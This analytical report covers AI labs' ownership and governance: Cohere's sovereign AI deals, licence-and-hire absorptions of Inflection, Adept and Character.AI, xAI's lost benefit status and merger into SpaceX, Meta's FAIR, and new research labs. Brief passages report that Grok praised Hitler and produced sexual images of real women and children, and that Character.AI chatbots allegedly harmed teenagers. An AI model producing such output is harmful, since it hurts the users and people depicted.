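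Cohere still promotes open science on its website, but its announcements of the September agreement and the October funding round do not mention Cohere Labs. The seven new models and tools Cohere listed in October are commercial products for jobs such as transcription, document search and coding. This is weak evidence of a decline in open science, since a company addressing investors would naturally talk about what it sells.

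In November Cohere said it expected to put more than C$4 billion into research, development and AI infrastructure in Canada through 2031. That total covers both scientists and data centres, and the promised jobs include engineering and product development as well as research. So Cohere could keep its promises while doing very little open-ended research.

### What "sovereign" AI means

Fortune (2026) describes sovereign AI as an effort by countries to have local companies build powerful models on local infrastructure, with control over data and attention to national priorities. The public purpose is reasonable, because a government that runs its tax office or army on a foreign company's model depends on that company and on the government that regulates it. Canada and Germany formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to reduce such dependence (Government of Canada, *Canada and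 Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

Cohere's claim is strongest on day-to-day control. A ministry that runs the model on its own disconnected machines can keep using it regardless of what Cohere, the US government or a cloud company decides. American law can compel companies within its reach to hand over data they hold abroad, but Cohere cannot hand over data it never receives. But these advantages come from how the customer installs the model, so a foreign developer's model could offer them too if its licence allowed the same installation.

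Cohere is less purely Canadian and European than its advertising suggests. Its investors include the American companies Nvidia, Oracle, Salesforce and Cisco, and a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. An American investor does not automatically control Cohere or see its customers' data. In September, when it announced the agreement with Aleph Alpha, Cohere (2026) said it had headquarters in Toronto, San Francisco and Germany. Six weeks later, when it announced the Canadian government's investment, it listed only Toronto as its headquarters and San Francisco as one of its other offices. Cohere also still needs advanced chips, whose leading designers are American.

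With the takeover, Germany is losing control of its best-known AI company to a Canadian one, even though Berlin wanted to depend less on foreign AI companies. The deal may still be an improvement, because Aleph Alpha could not have competed for long by itself and Canada is a close ally. The German digital ministry, BMDS, also has a partnership with France, Mistral and SAP to supply AI to public administrations, which gives it some protection against relying on Cohere alone.

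Sovereignty also helps sell AI services. Schwarz Digits cites a McKinsey estimate that sovereign needs will account for nearly $600 billion of a $1 trillion annual market for AI services. A definition that broad must include many customers who simply want good data security. Berlin also plans to be an anchor customer and to favour sovereign systems when it buys AI, so Cohere can use the label to win contracts it might not win on the quality of its models alone. Gomez maintains that no government should have to choose between capable AI and control. Governments may not have to choose for tasks such as searching documents or translating forms. But for the hardest work, such as finding security flaws in software, a government that excludes the American frontier labs is likely to get a weaker model, and it should take that into account when it decides.

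### Governments as shareholders

In 2024, Canada awarded Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, and it is now investing up to C$1.6 billion in the company. BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E* reports that the new money will arrive in stages as Cohere meets targets, including for jobs and revenue. Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada and invest C$1.7 billion in computing there by 2030.

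Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech companies* that the investment gave Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". At the planned valuation, the C$1.6 billion investment buys about 4.5% of Cohere, too little to control it by voting. Any control must come from the contract, whose commercial terms the government has kept secret. David Bexte, an opposition MP, objected to the secrecy in Juno News' *Carney’s $1.6B Cohere deal sparks Liberal insider controversy*. His objection is fair because taxpayers cannot judge what they have bought.

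Germany's finance ministry has approved a much cheaper arrangement, a one-euro stake in Cohere with extensive special rights, often called a golden share. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026), Cohere promises in return to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The digital ministry is exploring a larger stake. Cohere's published commitments to both governments mainly concern where it spends its money. Unlike OpenAI's settlement with California, they do not set a research mission or give anyone the power to stop an unsafe model.

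Canada had already seen an AI lab sold to a foreign company without such conditions. Element AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others founded in Montreal in 2016, raised about $257 million, some of it from Quebec's government and public pension fund. It had famous scientists but struggled to turn custom projects into products it could sell repeatedly. In 2020 ServiceNow, a Californian software company, bought it for a reported $230 million, less than investors had put in. ServiceNow kept most of the researchers and wound down the existing business. Cohere is in a much stronger position, with a product that hundreds of organisations pay for. Its promise to stay in Canada is meant to prevent a similar sale, but the government has not published what Cohere would owe if it broke that promise.

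## Labs absorbed by larger companies: Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and xAI

ServiceNow bought Element AI outright, as Google had bought DeepMind. In 2024, Microsoft, Amazon and Google each absorbed much of a smaller lab through a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company pays to use a lab's technology and hires its founders and researchers but does not buy the lab itself. Elon Musk merged his lab, xAI, first with his social network and then with his rocket company.

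### How Microsoft absorbed Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection AI in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, who had also worked at DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, an investor who sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its main product was Pi, a chatbot with a sympathetic manner. The company raised about $1.5 billion, most of it in 2023 from a group that included Microsoft.

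Microsoft announced the hiring on 19 March 2024. Inflection had about 70 employees, and Microsoft hired almost all of them, including Suleyman and Simonyan, according to the *Summary of phase 1 decision* from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI's Partnership a Merger* reports that another recruit, Jordan Hoffman, took charge of the division's London hub.

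Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, of which about $620 million was a licence fee and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of its staff. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use its technology and license it to others. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's stronger models, so the fee makes more sense as payment for the team than for the software.

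Inflection then used Microsoft's fee to pay its investors, who would otherwise have owned shares in a company with hardly any staff. According to press reports, the earliest investors would get back 1.5 times their money and those from the 2023 round 1.1 times. Paying everyone at those rates would have cost nearly $1.8 billion, far more than the fee. Either some investors settled for less or Inflection also used its own unspent cash.

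The remaining company kept the Inflection name, its technology and Pi. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI systems to businesses. White said in November 2024 that Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of large models.

### How Adept and Character.AI differed

Adept was building AI agents that could operate office software. In June 2024 Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, other co-founders and much of the staff, and licensed its models and data. The reported fee of about $330 million was less than the roughly $415 million Adept had raised. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus heavily on raising money for new models. It kept its existing models and concentrated on agent software for businesses.

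Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, had a much larger business. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. In August 2024 Google rehired both founders and hired about 30 of Character.AI's 130 employees, mostly people who trained its models. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, which gave investors about two and a half times the share price of the previous funding round.

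About 100 employees stayed at Character.AI, whose product had millions of users, but the company stopped training large models from scratch because of the cost. It now adapts other developers' open models.

All three deals left the labs unable to train frontier models, or at least no longer aiming to. The buyers also took a risk, because the researchers they hired could resign. Shazeer left Google for OpenAI less than two years after the Character.AI deal.

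### When hiring a team counts as a merger

American law requires companies to notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring a lab's staff does not count as such a purchase, and neither, generally, does taking a non-exclusive licence. A company can therefore complete a licence-and-hire deal within days, without the waiting period that applies to an ordinary acquisition. Buyers may also choose this kind of deal because it lets them avoid taking on most of the lab's debts and legal liabilities.

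British merger law is broader. The CMA's *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024) records that the CMA invited comments in April 2024, opened a formal inquiry in July and announced its decision on 4 September. The CMA had to decide whether two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct. An enterprise here means a set of business activities, which need not be a separate company.

The CMA reasoned that AI technology goes out of date quickly unless people keep developing it, so the development team is the core of any business that makes large models or chatbots. Microsoft had acquired Inflection's team and its know-how, and the licence let the team continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots.

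The authority added that acquiring a team with relevant know-how "may" fall under merger law even without other assets. It did not have to apply that principle here, because Microsoft had also acquired the licence.

The deal also had to meet a size test for the authority to have power over it. A deal can meet this test if the two businesses together supply at least 25% of a product in Britain and the deal increases that share. The authority measured visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found a combined share above 25%, of which Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it judged that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since investing in 2019. Without ChatGPT, the deal might not have met the test.

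The authority found that it had the power to intervene, but it cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. Pi was broadly as capable as many rival chatbots, but Inflection had neither kept up nor greatly increased its number of users. Competitors were not worried about Pi's emotional skills and could copy them if customers began to value them. Inflection's business service was at an early stage, and no potential customer the authority heard from could name a feature that made it more attractive than established rivals.

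That reasoning is sound for the chatbot market in 2024. It is less convincing about what a well-funded team might have built later, although the authority did consider Inflection's plans and thought the company would have struggled to achieve them. The authority could reach a different decision about a team with a popular product.

In March 2025 the authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but found that this had not grown into control. The authority therefore did not treat Microsoft's investment of billions in OpenAI as a merger, although it did treat the company's hiring of about 70 people from another lab as one.

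The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger in substance, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's competition authority reached a similar view in November 2024, but found that it could not act because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

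The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into the Inflection deal and Amazon's deal with Adept in 2024, and in 2025 the Justice Department was reported to be examining Google's deal with Character.AI. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a court case. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. Weeks earlier, the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to a licence-and-hire deal with a smaller chip designer, Groq, for a reported $20 billion.

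### The mission left behind

These reviews concerned competition. No regulator examined whether Microsoft would keep Inflection's promises to the public, and Inflection's legal form did not require Microsoft to keep them.

A public benefit corporation's legal duty binds its directors and does not apply to employees who leave for another company. The CMA described the Inflection team's aim as "creating personal AI for everyone" and found that the team could pursue the same product plans at Microsoft. The work therefore moved to an ordinary corporation, while the duty stayed with Inflection, which had lost most of the people doing the work. A licence-and-hire deal can thus separate a mission from its legal protection without any amendment to the company's charter.

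The research continued at Microsoft, where in August 2025 Suleyman's division released MAI-1-preview, a large model it had trained itself. Inflection's safety staff are harder to trace because neither company has published an account of where they went. In 2023, Inflection and Microsoft had both signed the White House's voluntary safety commitments, which were not legally binding.

Character.AI had a more immediate problem because it still had millions of users, many of them young, after losing its founders and many of the people who had built its models. Families sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging that its chatbots had harmed teenagers and contributed to suicides. Google argued that Character.AI was a separate business, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended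 conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of the cases. Google faced these lawsuits even though it had not bought Character.AI, but a settlement does not establish who was responsible.

### xAI's 13 months as a benefit corporation

Musk founded xAI with 11 researchers in 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. SilverFlume, Nevada's business portal, lists the company's formation date as 9 March in its *Filing History* (2023). xAI began as an ordinary for-profit corporation. In April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

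xAI's stated purpose in its charter was to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to publish a report on its public impact and an outsider to assess its compliance every year. These reporting duties were stricter than those Delaware places on OpenAI and Anthropic.

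xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024, after about 13 months. It made no public announcement. Its shareholders presumably knew, because a change of this kind needs their vote, but the news reached almost nobody else.

In November 2024, xAI joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. xAI described itself in the case as a Nevada benefit corporation, although it had ceased to be one six months earlier. It did so again on 22 May 2025 in Musk and X.AI Corp.'s *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), which describes the company as a "public benefit corporation" that wants AI development to be safe and responsible "for all stakeholders and society at large".

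The later mistake has a partly innocent explanation. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to change only certain claims, and a footnote in the *Second Amended Complaint* says that they left almost everything else as it was. But the description was already wrong in November 2024. The lawyers may not have known that the company had given up its public-interest status, and nothing public shows that anyone meant to mislead the court, but the company still told a judge that it had that status.

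OpenAI apparently did not notice that xAI was no longer a public benefit corporation, though it had good reason to. Its counterclaims of April 2025 described xAI as one, in nearly the same words xAI's own lawyers had used (OpenAI, 2025). In July the Future of Life Institute (2025) still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in its comparison of AI companies. Anyone could have checked the Nevada register, but people seem to have relied on the company's own description.

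Reporters and a legal advocacy group made the change public on 25 August 2025. Three days later, xAI sued a former engineer for allegedly taking trade secrets to OpenAI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) describes the company simply as "a Nevada corporation".

### From xAI to a division of SpaceX

xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025 in an exchange of shares that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. SpaceX then acquired the combined company on 2 February 2026, at $250 billion.

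Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each merger. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) therefore treats the mergers as transactions "between entities under common control" and presents past accounts as if the companies had always been combined. Musk kept control of xAI when he merged it into a larger company, whereas DeepMind's founders gave up control of their lab when they sold it to Google.

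SpaceX listed on the stock market on 12 June 2026. It has one class of share for the public, with one vote each, and a Class B with ten votes each. Class B holders elect most of the board, and both classes together elect the rest. Musk can choose all the directors as long as he holds a majority of the Class B votes and of the combined vote. (The draft of 1 June left his exact percentage blank, but SpaceX told investors that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes.)

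The listing therefore brought in public shareholders without giving them control. Anthropic's public shareholders are in a similar position, but The Straits Times contrasts Musk's concentrated power with the power spread among Anthropic's founders.

All 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. In April, Michael Nicolls, a senior executive at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, became president of xAI. The business has since changed its name twice and is now SpaceX Super Intelligence.

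SpaceX gives xAI access to far more money than the lab could earn for itself, including money from investors and satellite internet customers. The AI division, which includes X and the Grok chatbot, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. It also accounted for $7.72 billion of the $10.1 billion that SpaceX spent on equipment and buildings in that quarter. SpaceX as a whole had a net loss of $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

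A lab that falls behind in research can still rent computing capacity to the leaders. The division, for example, earns money by renting some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic, a competitor.

### What became of xAI's mission and safety work

xAI had two stated purposes, and they fared differently. Its scientific aim survives, at least in words. SpaceX calls Grok "a core pillar of our mission to advance humanity's understanding of the universe". The charter's commitment to society and the environment ended with the benefit status.

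In June 2024, a month after xAI dropped its benefit corporation status, Memphis officials announced the company's plan for a giant data centre in the city, and xAI brought in gas-burning generators to power it. Reuters reported in July 2026 that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines for a second data centre without federal air permits, and civil rights groups have sued over the pollution. The timing does not show that xAI changed its charter so that it could use the generators. It could have installed them as a benefit corporation, but it would have had to address them in a public report.

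During the OpenAI trial in April 2026, a lawyer asked Musk whether being for-profit was a safety risk for an AI company. Musk said that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He objected to converting a charity into a business, not to AI businesses in general. That position is consistent with his running xAI, but it gives no reason to think xAI is safer than OpenAI.

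Musk also acknowledged that xAI had not released its latest models openly, the Piedmont Exedra reported. A lack of openness had been one of his complaints about OpenAI. When the lawyer asked why he had never founded a nonprofit to develop artificial general intelligence, Musk answered that he had founded one, OpenAI.

Former employees told *The Verge* in February 2026 that xAI no longer had a working safety organisation. Musk replied that safety was everybody's job and dismissed separate safety departments as powerless bodies meant to calm outsiders. He has a point that such departments can lack power, and OpenAI's Superalignment team is an example. But Grok's record offers little evidence that xAI's approach was better. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler on X, and from December users got it to produce sexual images of real women and of children. Regulators in several countries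 investigated, and X restricted image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers but left it free in the Grok app.

xAI was given a failing grade by the Future of Life Institute's reviewers in July 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grade is a panel's judgement, and DeepSeek and Mistral also failed. It cannot be used to separate the effect of joining SpaceX from that of Musk's own choices, since he was in charge before and after the merger.

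## Meta's research lab and the new labs founded by departing scientists

Facebook, now Meta, built its own AI research lab instead of buying one. In December 2013 it set up Facebook AI Research (FAIR) under Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who had helped invent the methods behind modern image recognition. For about a decade, FAIR published nearly all of its work. Meta then reorganised its AI work around products, and at the end of 2025 LeCun left to start his own lab. Several other well-known scientists have also left large companies to start labs, and have raised billions of dollars before having a product to sell.

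### Open research paid for by advertising

LeCun has said that open publication was one of his conditions for taking the job. FAIR's researchers published their papers and usually their code. Their most widely used release was PyTorch, a free software toolkit for building neural networks, which OpenAI and many other competitors adopted.

This openness did little harm to Facebook's business, because nearly all its revenue came from advertising. A rival couldn't take Facebook's users by reading a FAIR paper on recognising objects in photographs. Publishing also helped Facebook hire scientists who would otherwise have stayed in universities. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, argued similarly in July 2024 that Meta could give away its Llama language models because selling access to models was not its business. That is a sound commercial reason for openness, but only as long as the company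 doesn't want to sell the models or keep an advantage over rivals.

### From FAIR to Meta Superintelligence Labs

FAIR built the first Llama model, which Meta released to researchers in February 2023. The same month, Zuckerberg created a separate group for generative AI products, and that group developed the later versions. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the FAIR researchers behind the first Llama, left to co-found Mistral. FAIR kept its longer-term projects but no longer ran the work that mattered most to Meta.

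Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed developers. Meta had also entered a specially tuned version in a popular public ranking, so the score there did not apply to the version people could download. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which absorbed all of Meta's AI groups, including FAIR, and LeCun began reporting to Wang.

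In August 2025 Wang told staff that FAIR would be an "innovation engine" for MSL, supplying ideas to TBD Lab, the small team that trains Meta's largest models. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs at MSL, from FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but not from TBD Lab. Wang explained that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to reach a decision, which may well be true of a group that had grown to several thousand people. But Meta kept hiring for TBD Lab, so the cuts look more like a choice about which research to fund than a general effort to save money.

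LeCun announced his departure in November. He disagreed with Meta over science as well as organisation. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end, while MSL was built to train bigger and better ones. Meta had good reason to back the approach that was working for its competitors. For most of FAIR's history, though, Meta had not needed to choose, because LeCun's projects did not compete with a flagship product for compute.

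Meta's releases have since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. When MSL released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Meta kept the model closed and said it hoped to open later versions. FAIR still publishes papers and releases specialised models, such as one that picks out objects in images and video. However, The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had angered some FAIR researchers by requiring an extra review before they could publish.

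Meta's safety argument for keeping models closed may be sincere, since nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. But Meta adopted the argument at about the time it began spending enough on models to want a return, and a closed model serves both aims. Like DeepMind, Meta still publishes mostly the research that matters least to its main product.

### AMI Labs

LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), is based in Paris. Its chief executive, Alex LeBrun, worked under LeCun at Meta, which had bought LeBrun's start-up, Wit.ai. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, LeBrun manages the company so that LeCun can concentrate on the science.

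AMI is trying to build world models. Unlike a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of text, a world model learns a simplified representation of a situation and predicts how it will change, including in response to a given action. A robot with a good world model could compare several ways of picking up a glass before moving its arm. LeCun thinks AI needs this ability in order to plan well, and that it won't learn it from text alone.

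AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) puts the company's valuation before the investment at $3.5 billion, which would give the new investors about 23% of the company. AMI has not announced a public benefit purpose or any other mission protection, so its research depends on LeCun and LeBrun keeping their shareholders' support.

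AMI has no product, though a partner is waiting for one. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder, said in September that the company was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which relays a TechCrunch report. *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, an online encyclopedia article, puts a saleable product about five years away.

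### The partnership with Nabla

Nabla sells software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. More than 150 health systems and other care providers were using it by December 2025, when the company announced an exclusive partnership with AMI. Exclusive deals with one customer are a common way for research to turn into product development, so this one will help show whether AMI can work with an applied sector and remain a research lab.

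The two companies have unusually close ties. LeBrun co-founded Nabla and was its chief executive until he moved to AMI. Nabla (2025) announced that he would stay on as its chairman and chief AI scientist. (A Nabla post from March 2026 still gives his title as chief executive, though the byline may have been out of date.) LeCun was a founding investor in Nabla and has long advised it. The venture capital firms Cathay Innovation and HV Capital have invested in both companies.

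Nabla receives first access to AMI's world models. Built In describes this as given in exchange for Nabla's support for LeBrun's move, so the deal partly compensates Nabla for losing its chief executive. Nabla hopes to use the models for agents that act within a clinic's systems instead of only writing notes. In *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) expect the technology to offer "what-if" simulation, the use of images and signals such as heart rate, decisions that people can audit, and a credible route through regulation.

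It is less clear what AMI gets in return. Sacra's *AMI Labs*, an analyst's profile, says a partner like Nabla supplies medical data and a real setting for testing the models. Neither company's announcement promises AMI any data, and the companies have not published their contract. Whether AMI receives data matters to patients because recordings of appointments are among the most sensitive data a company can hold, and a hospital that buys a note-taking tool has not necessarily agreed to help train a research lab's models.

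Nabla's medical claims are still unproven. It calls the future systems "FDA-certifiable", but the FDA reviews particular devices for particular uses and does not certify a kind of AI in advance. Nabla also presents world models as deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), but developers can make a language model very nearly deterministic too, by switching off the random choice of words. Doctors also need the output to be right, and a deterministic world model could predict the same wrong outcome for a patient every time. Only clinical testing can show whether its predictions are right.

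So far the partnership does not seem to have pulled AMI away from research. AMI has raised more than eight times the $120 million that Nabla had raised in total, so it can afford to keep Nabla waiting, and it has not publicly committed to a delivery date. The risk is that the two companies share leadership. LeBrun is Nabla's chairman and also decides how AMI spends its time, which gives Nabla influence that an ordinary customer would not have. If Nabla needs a working clinical model in 2028 and AMI's scientists want three more years, he will have duties to both companies. But these ties could also protect the research, since LeBrun and LeCun know how immature the technology is and may be more patient than a customer who had only seen a sales presentation.

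### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. It has offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and about 50 employees. The company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and reliably does what they intend. It told investors not to expect it to sell anything before it has built that AI.

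Investors accepted this and gave SSI $1 billion within four months, then about $2 billion more in 2025. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that the 2025 round valued SSI at $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. The chip maker Nvidia also invested in July 2026. NVIDIA (2026) did not disclose the amount, but Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) cites a Reuters report of $5 billion. That brings the total to about $8 billion, which will last longer because SSI has no users to serve.

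Reuters described SSI in 2024 as having a regular for-profit structure, although Sutskever had reason to want legal protection for his lab. At OpenAI, he had seen the nonprofit board lose its fight with Altman, and then his safety team run short of compute. SSI relies on having no products, and therefore no product deadlines, to protect its safety work from commercial pressure. This could work better than a charter nobody enforces, but only while SSI's money lasts, and no outsider could object if Sutskever changed his mind. He said in a November 2025 interview that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

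SSI is also far more secretive than FAIR was. Job candidates have had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking box, and the company has published almost nothing about its methods. Nvidia said it invested after getting "rare access" to the research. A lab can therefore be devoted to research and still share it only with investors. This secrecy is a serious weakness in a lab that promises safety, because outside scientists can't check whether its approach is safe.

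The arrangement with Nvidia includes access to Nvidia's next-generation chips, which is supposed to increase SSI's compute tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* expects Nvidia to recover its investment through SSI's chip purchases. The August 2026 article also reported that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product, and that one of them, Gavin Baker, had said a first model was days away. No launch is publicly known to have followed. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, which covers events up to mid-October, still describes SSI as deliberately shipping nothing.

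### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals announced Discovery Loop, a Delaware public benefit corporation, on 5 August 2026, the day Google reorganised DeepMind. The four have left Google, but Alphabet is an investor in Discovery Loop and its supplier of computing, under what Wilson Sonsini (2026), the company's law firm, calls a long-term partnership.

The company wants to automate the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running the test, evaluating the result and using it to choose the next test. It is starting with machine learning, where an experiment is a computer program and needs no laboratory, and hopes to move on to other sciences and engineering.

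On 2 December, Discovery Loop announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. More than 200 individuals also invested, including the CRISPR scientist Jennifer Doudna and LeCun. The company did not disclose its valuation. In September it had been discussing a valuation of $50 billion, weeks after seeking money at about $10 billion, according to Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean*.

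Discovery Loop has 43 employees and no product on sale. It plans to use its systems to speed up its own work before offering them to others, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones para su* (2026). Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and says that staff are at least ten times as productive as people he has seen elsewhere. He does not name his measures, and the number of loops is not evidence of how many improved anything. He also writes that the company has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies.

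According to Axios, Dean told *The New York Times* that the founders might make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. The company's legal form allows this, but the founders have not announced a body like Anthropic's Trust to make sure they do so.

### What investors are paying for

Journalists and investors call companies like these neolabs. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 neolabs founded within two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten, had released anything commercial, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

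The new labs differ widely in how much they want to make money. In January 2026, Russell Brandom of TechCrunch proposed a five-level scale of commercial ambition. Level 5 companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, already make millions of dollars a day. A level 4 lab has a detailed plan for making a lot of money, a level 3 lab has promising product ideas that it has not made public, and a level 2 lab has the outline of a plan. Level 1 labs are not trying to make money for now, and Brandom put SSI in this group.

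He did not rate the other two. AMI probably belongs at level 2, since according to Sacra it plans to charge businesses for access to its models, but it has announced no products or dates. Discovery Loop is closer to level 3. The scale is designed to measure intentions rather than success, which makes it useful for companies with no revenue. It is less useful for distinguishing companies that lack commercial ambition from those that plan to wait a long time before selling anything. SSI, for example, scores lowest, although the one product it plans would be worth more than anything its rivals sell today.

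This funding may mean that investors will now pay for research itself. They have agreed to go without revenue for years, which few would have done in 2015, and SSI raised $5 billion more after two years without a product. The sums are still small compared with what the frontier labs spend. All 29 neolabs together raised about half the cash that OpenAI alone expects to burn in 2026.

The evidence better fits the other reading, that investors have only postponed their demand for products. A venture capital fund normally has to return money to its own backers within about ten years, so its managers can wait five years for AMI but can't support research indefinitely. If Globes is right, the pressure on SSI began after only two years. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, already sells a tool for customising models and has released its own model.

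FutureSearch, a forecasting company, adds that patience makes sense only if AI progress is slow. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has a competitive model. Its median forecasts for when each lab will have a frontier model are 2031 for SSI, 2038 for Discovery Loop and 2039 for AMI. These forecasts have very wide margins of error, and FutureSearch concedes that its measures are a poor fit for AMI because text-based rankings would miss a good world model. It also assumes that investors profit only if a lab reaches the frontier, although they could profit in other ways.

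Likomanova, whose employer, Radical Ventures, co-led Discovery Loop's funding, writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that a growing number of investors regard elite researchers as an asset in their own right. If a lab fails commercially, a large technology company may still pay for the team. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Gross, who was then SSI's chief executive.

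This protection is weaker than it sounds at current valuations. Even Google's exceptionally large reported payment in the Character.AI deal was less than a tenth of SSI's 2025 valuation. Researchers can also leave without any payment to the investors, as Gross did. A sale of the team would recover the investors' money but would not save the research, because the scientists would go back to working for the kind of company they had left, on projects it chose.

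## What the labs study: evidence from publications, disclosure and computing budgets

Most of the evidence about research priorities in the earlier cases came from people inside the labs, who often disagreed. Outsiders can also count what labs publish, score what they disclose about their models and estimate how they divide their compute. Each measure captures only part of a lab's priorities, and the results don't all agree.

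### Who writes and funds AI papers

Companies' share of AI research was growing long before ChatGPT. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had an author from industry, up from 22% in 2000. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose much faster, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, probably because training a large model takes far more compute than the research behind most papers.

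Companies can influence research by funding it as well as by employing researchers. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) used acknowledgements to identify the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Papers with company funding from 2018 to 2022 had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no acknowledged funder.

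The paper's results hardly support the "greater insularity" that its full title also claims for this research. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but papers in each of the other two groups cited their own group by a wider margin. Company-funded papers cited newer work than unfunded papers did, but only by about three months.

Two of the paper's statistics also exaggerate the link between funding and influence. It describes 12% of company-funded papers as highly cited, against 4% of those with public or nonprofit funding. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its total number of papers. That ratio falls as a group grows, even if its papers are cited just as often, and the group with public or nonprofit funding was five times as large. Gnewuch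 and Ruas also write that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but 0.133 is the correlation they report. The share of variation explained is the square of that correlation, which is less than 2%.

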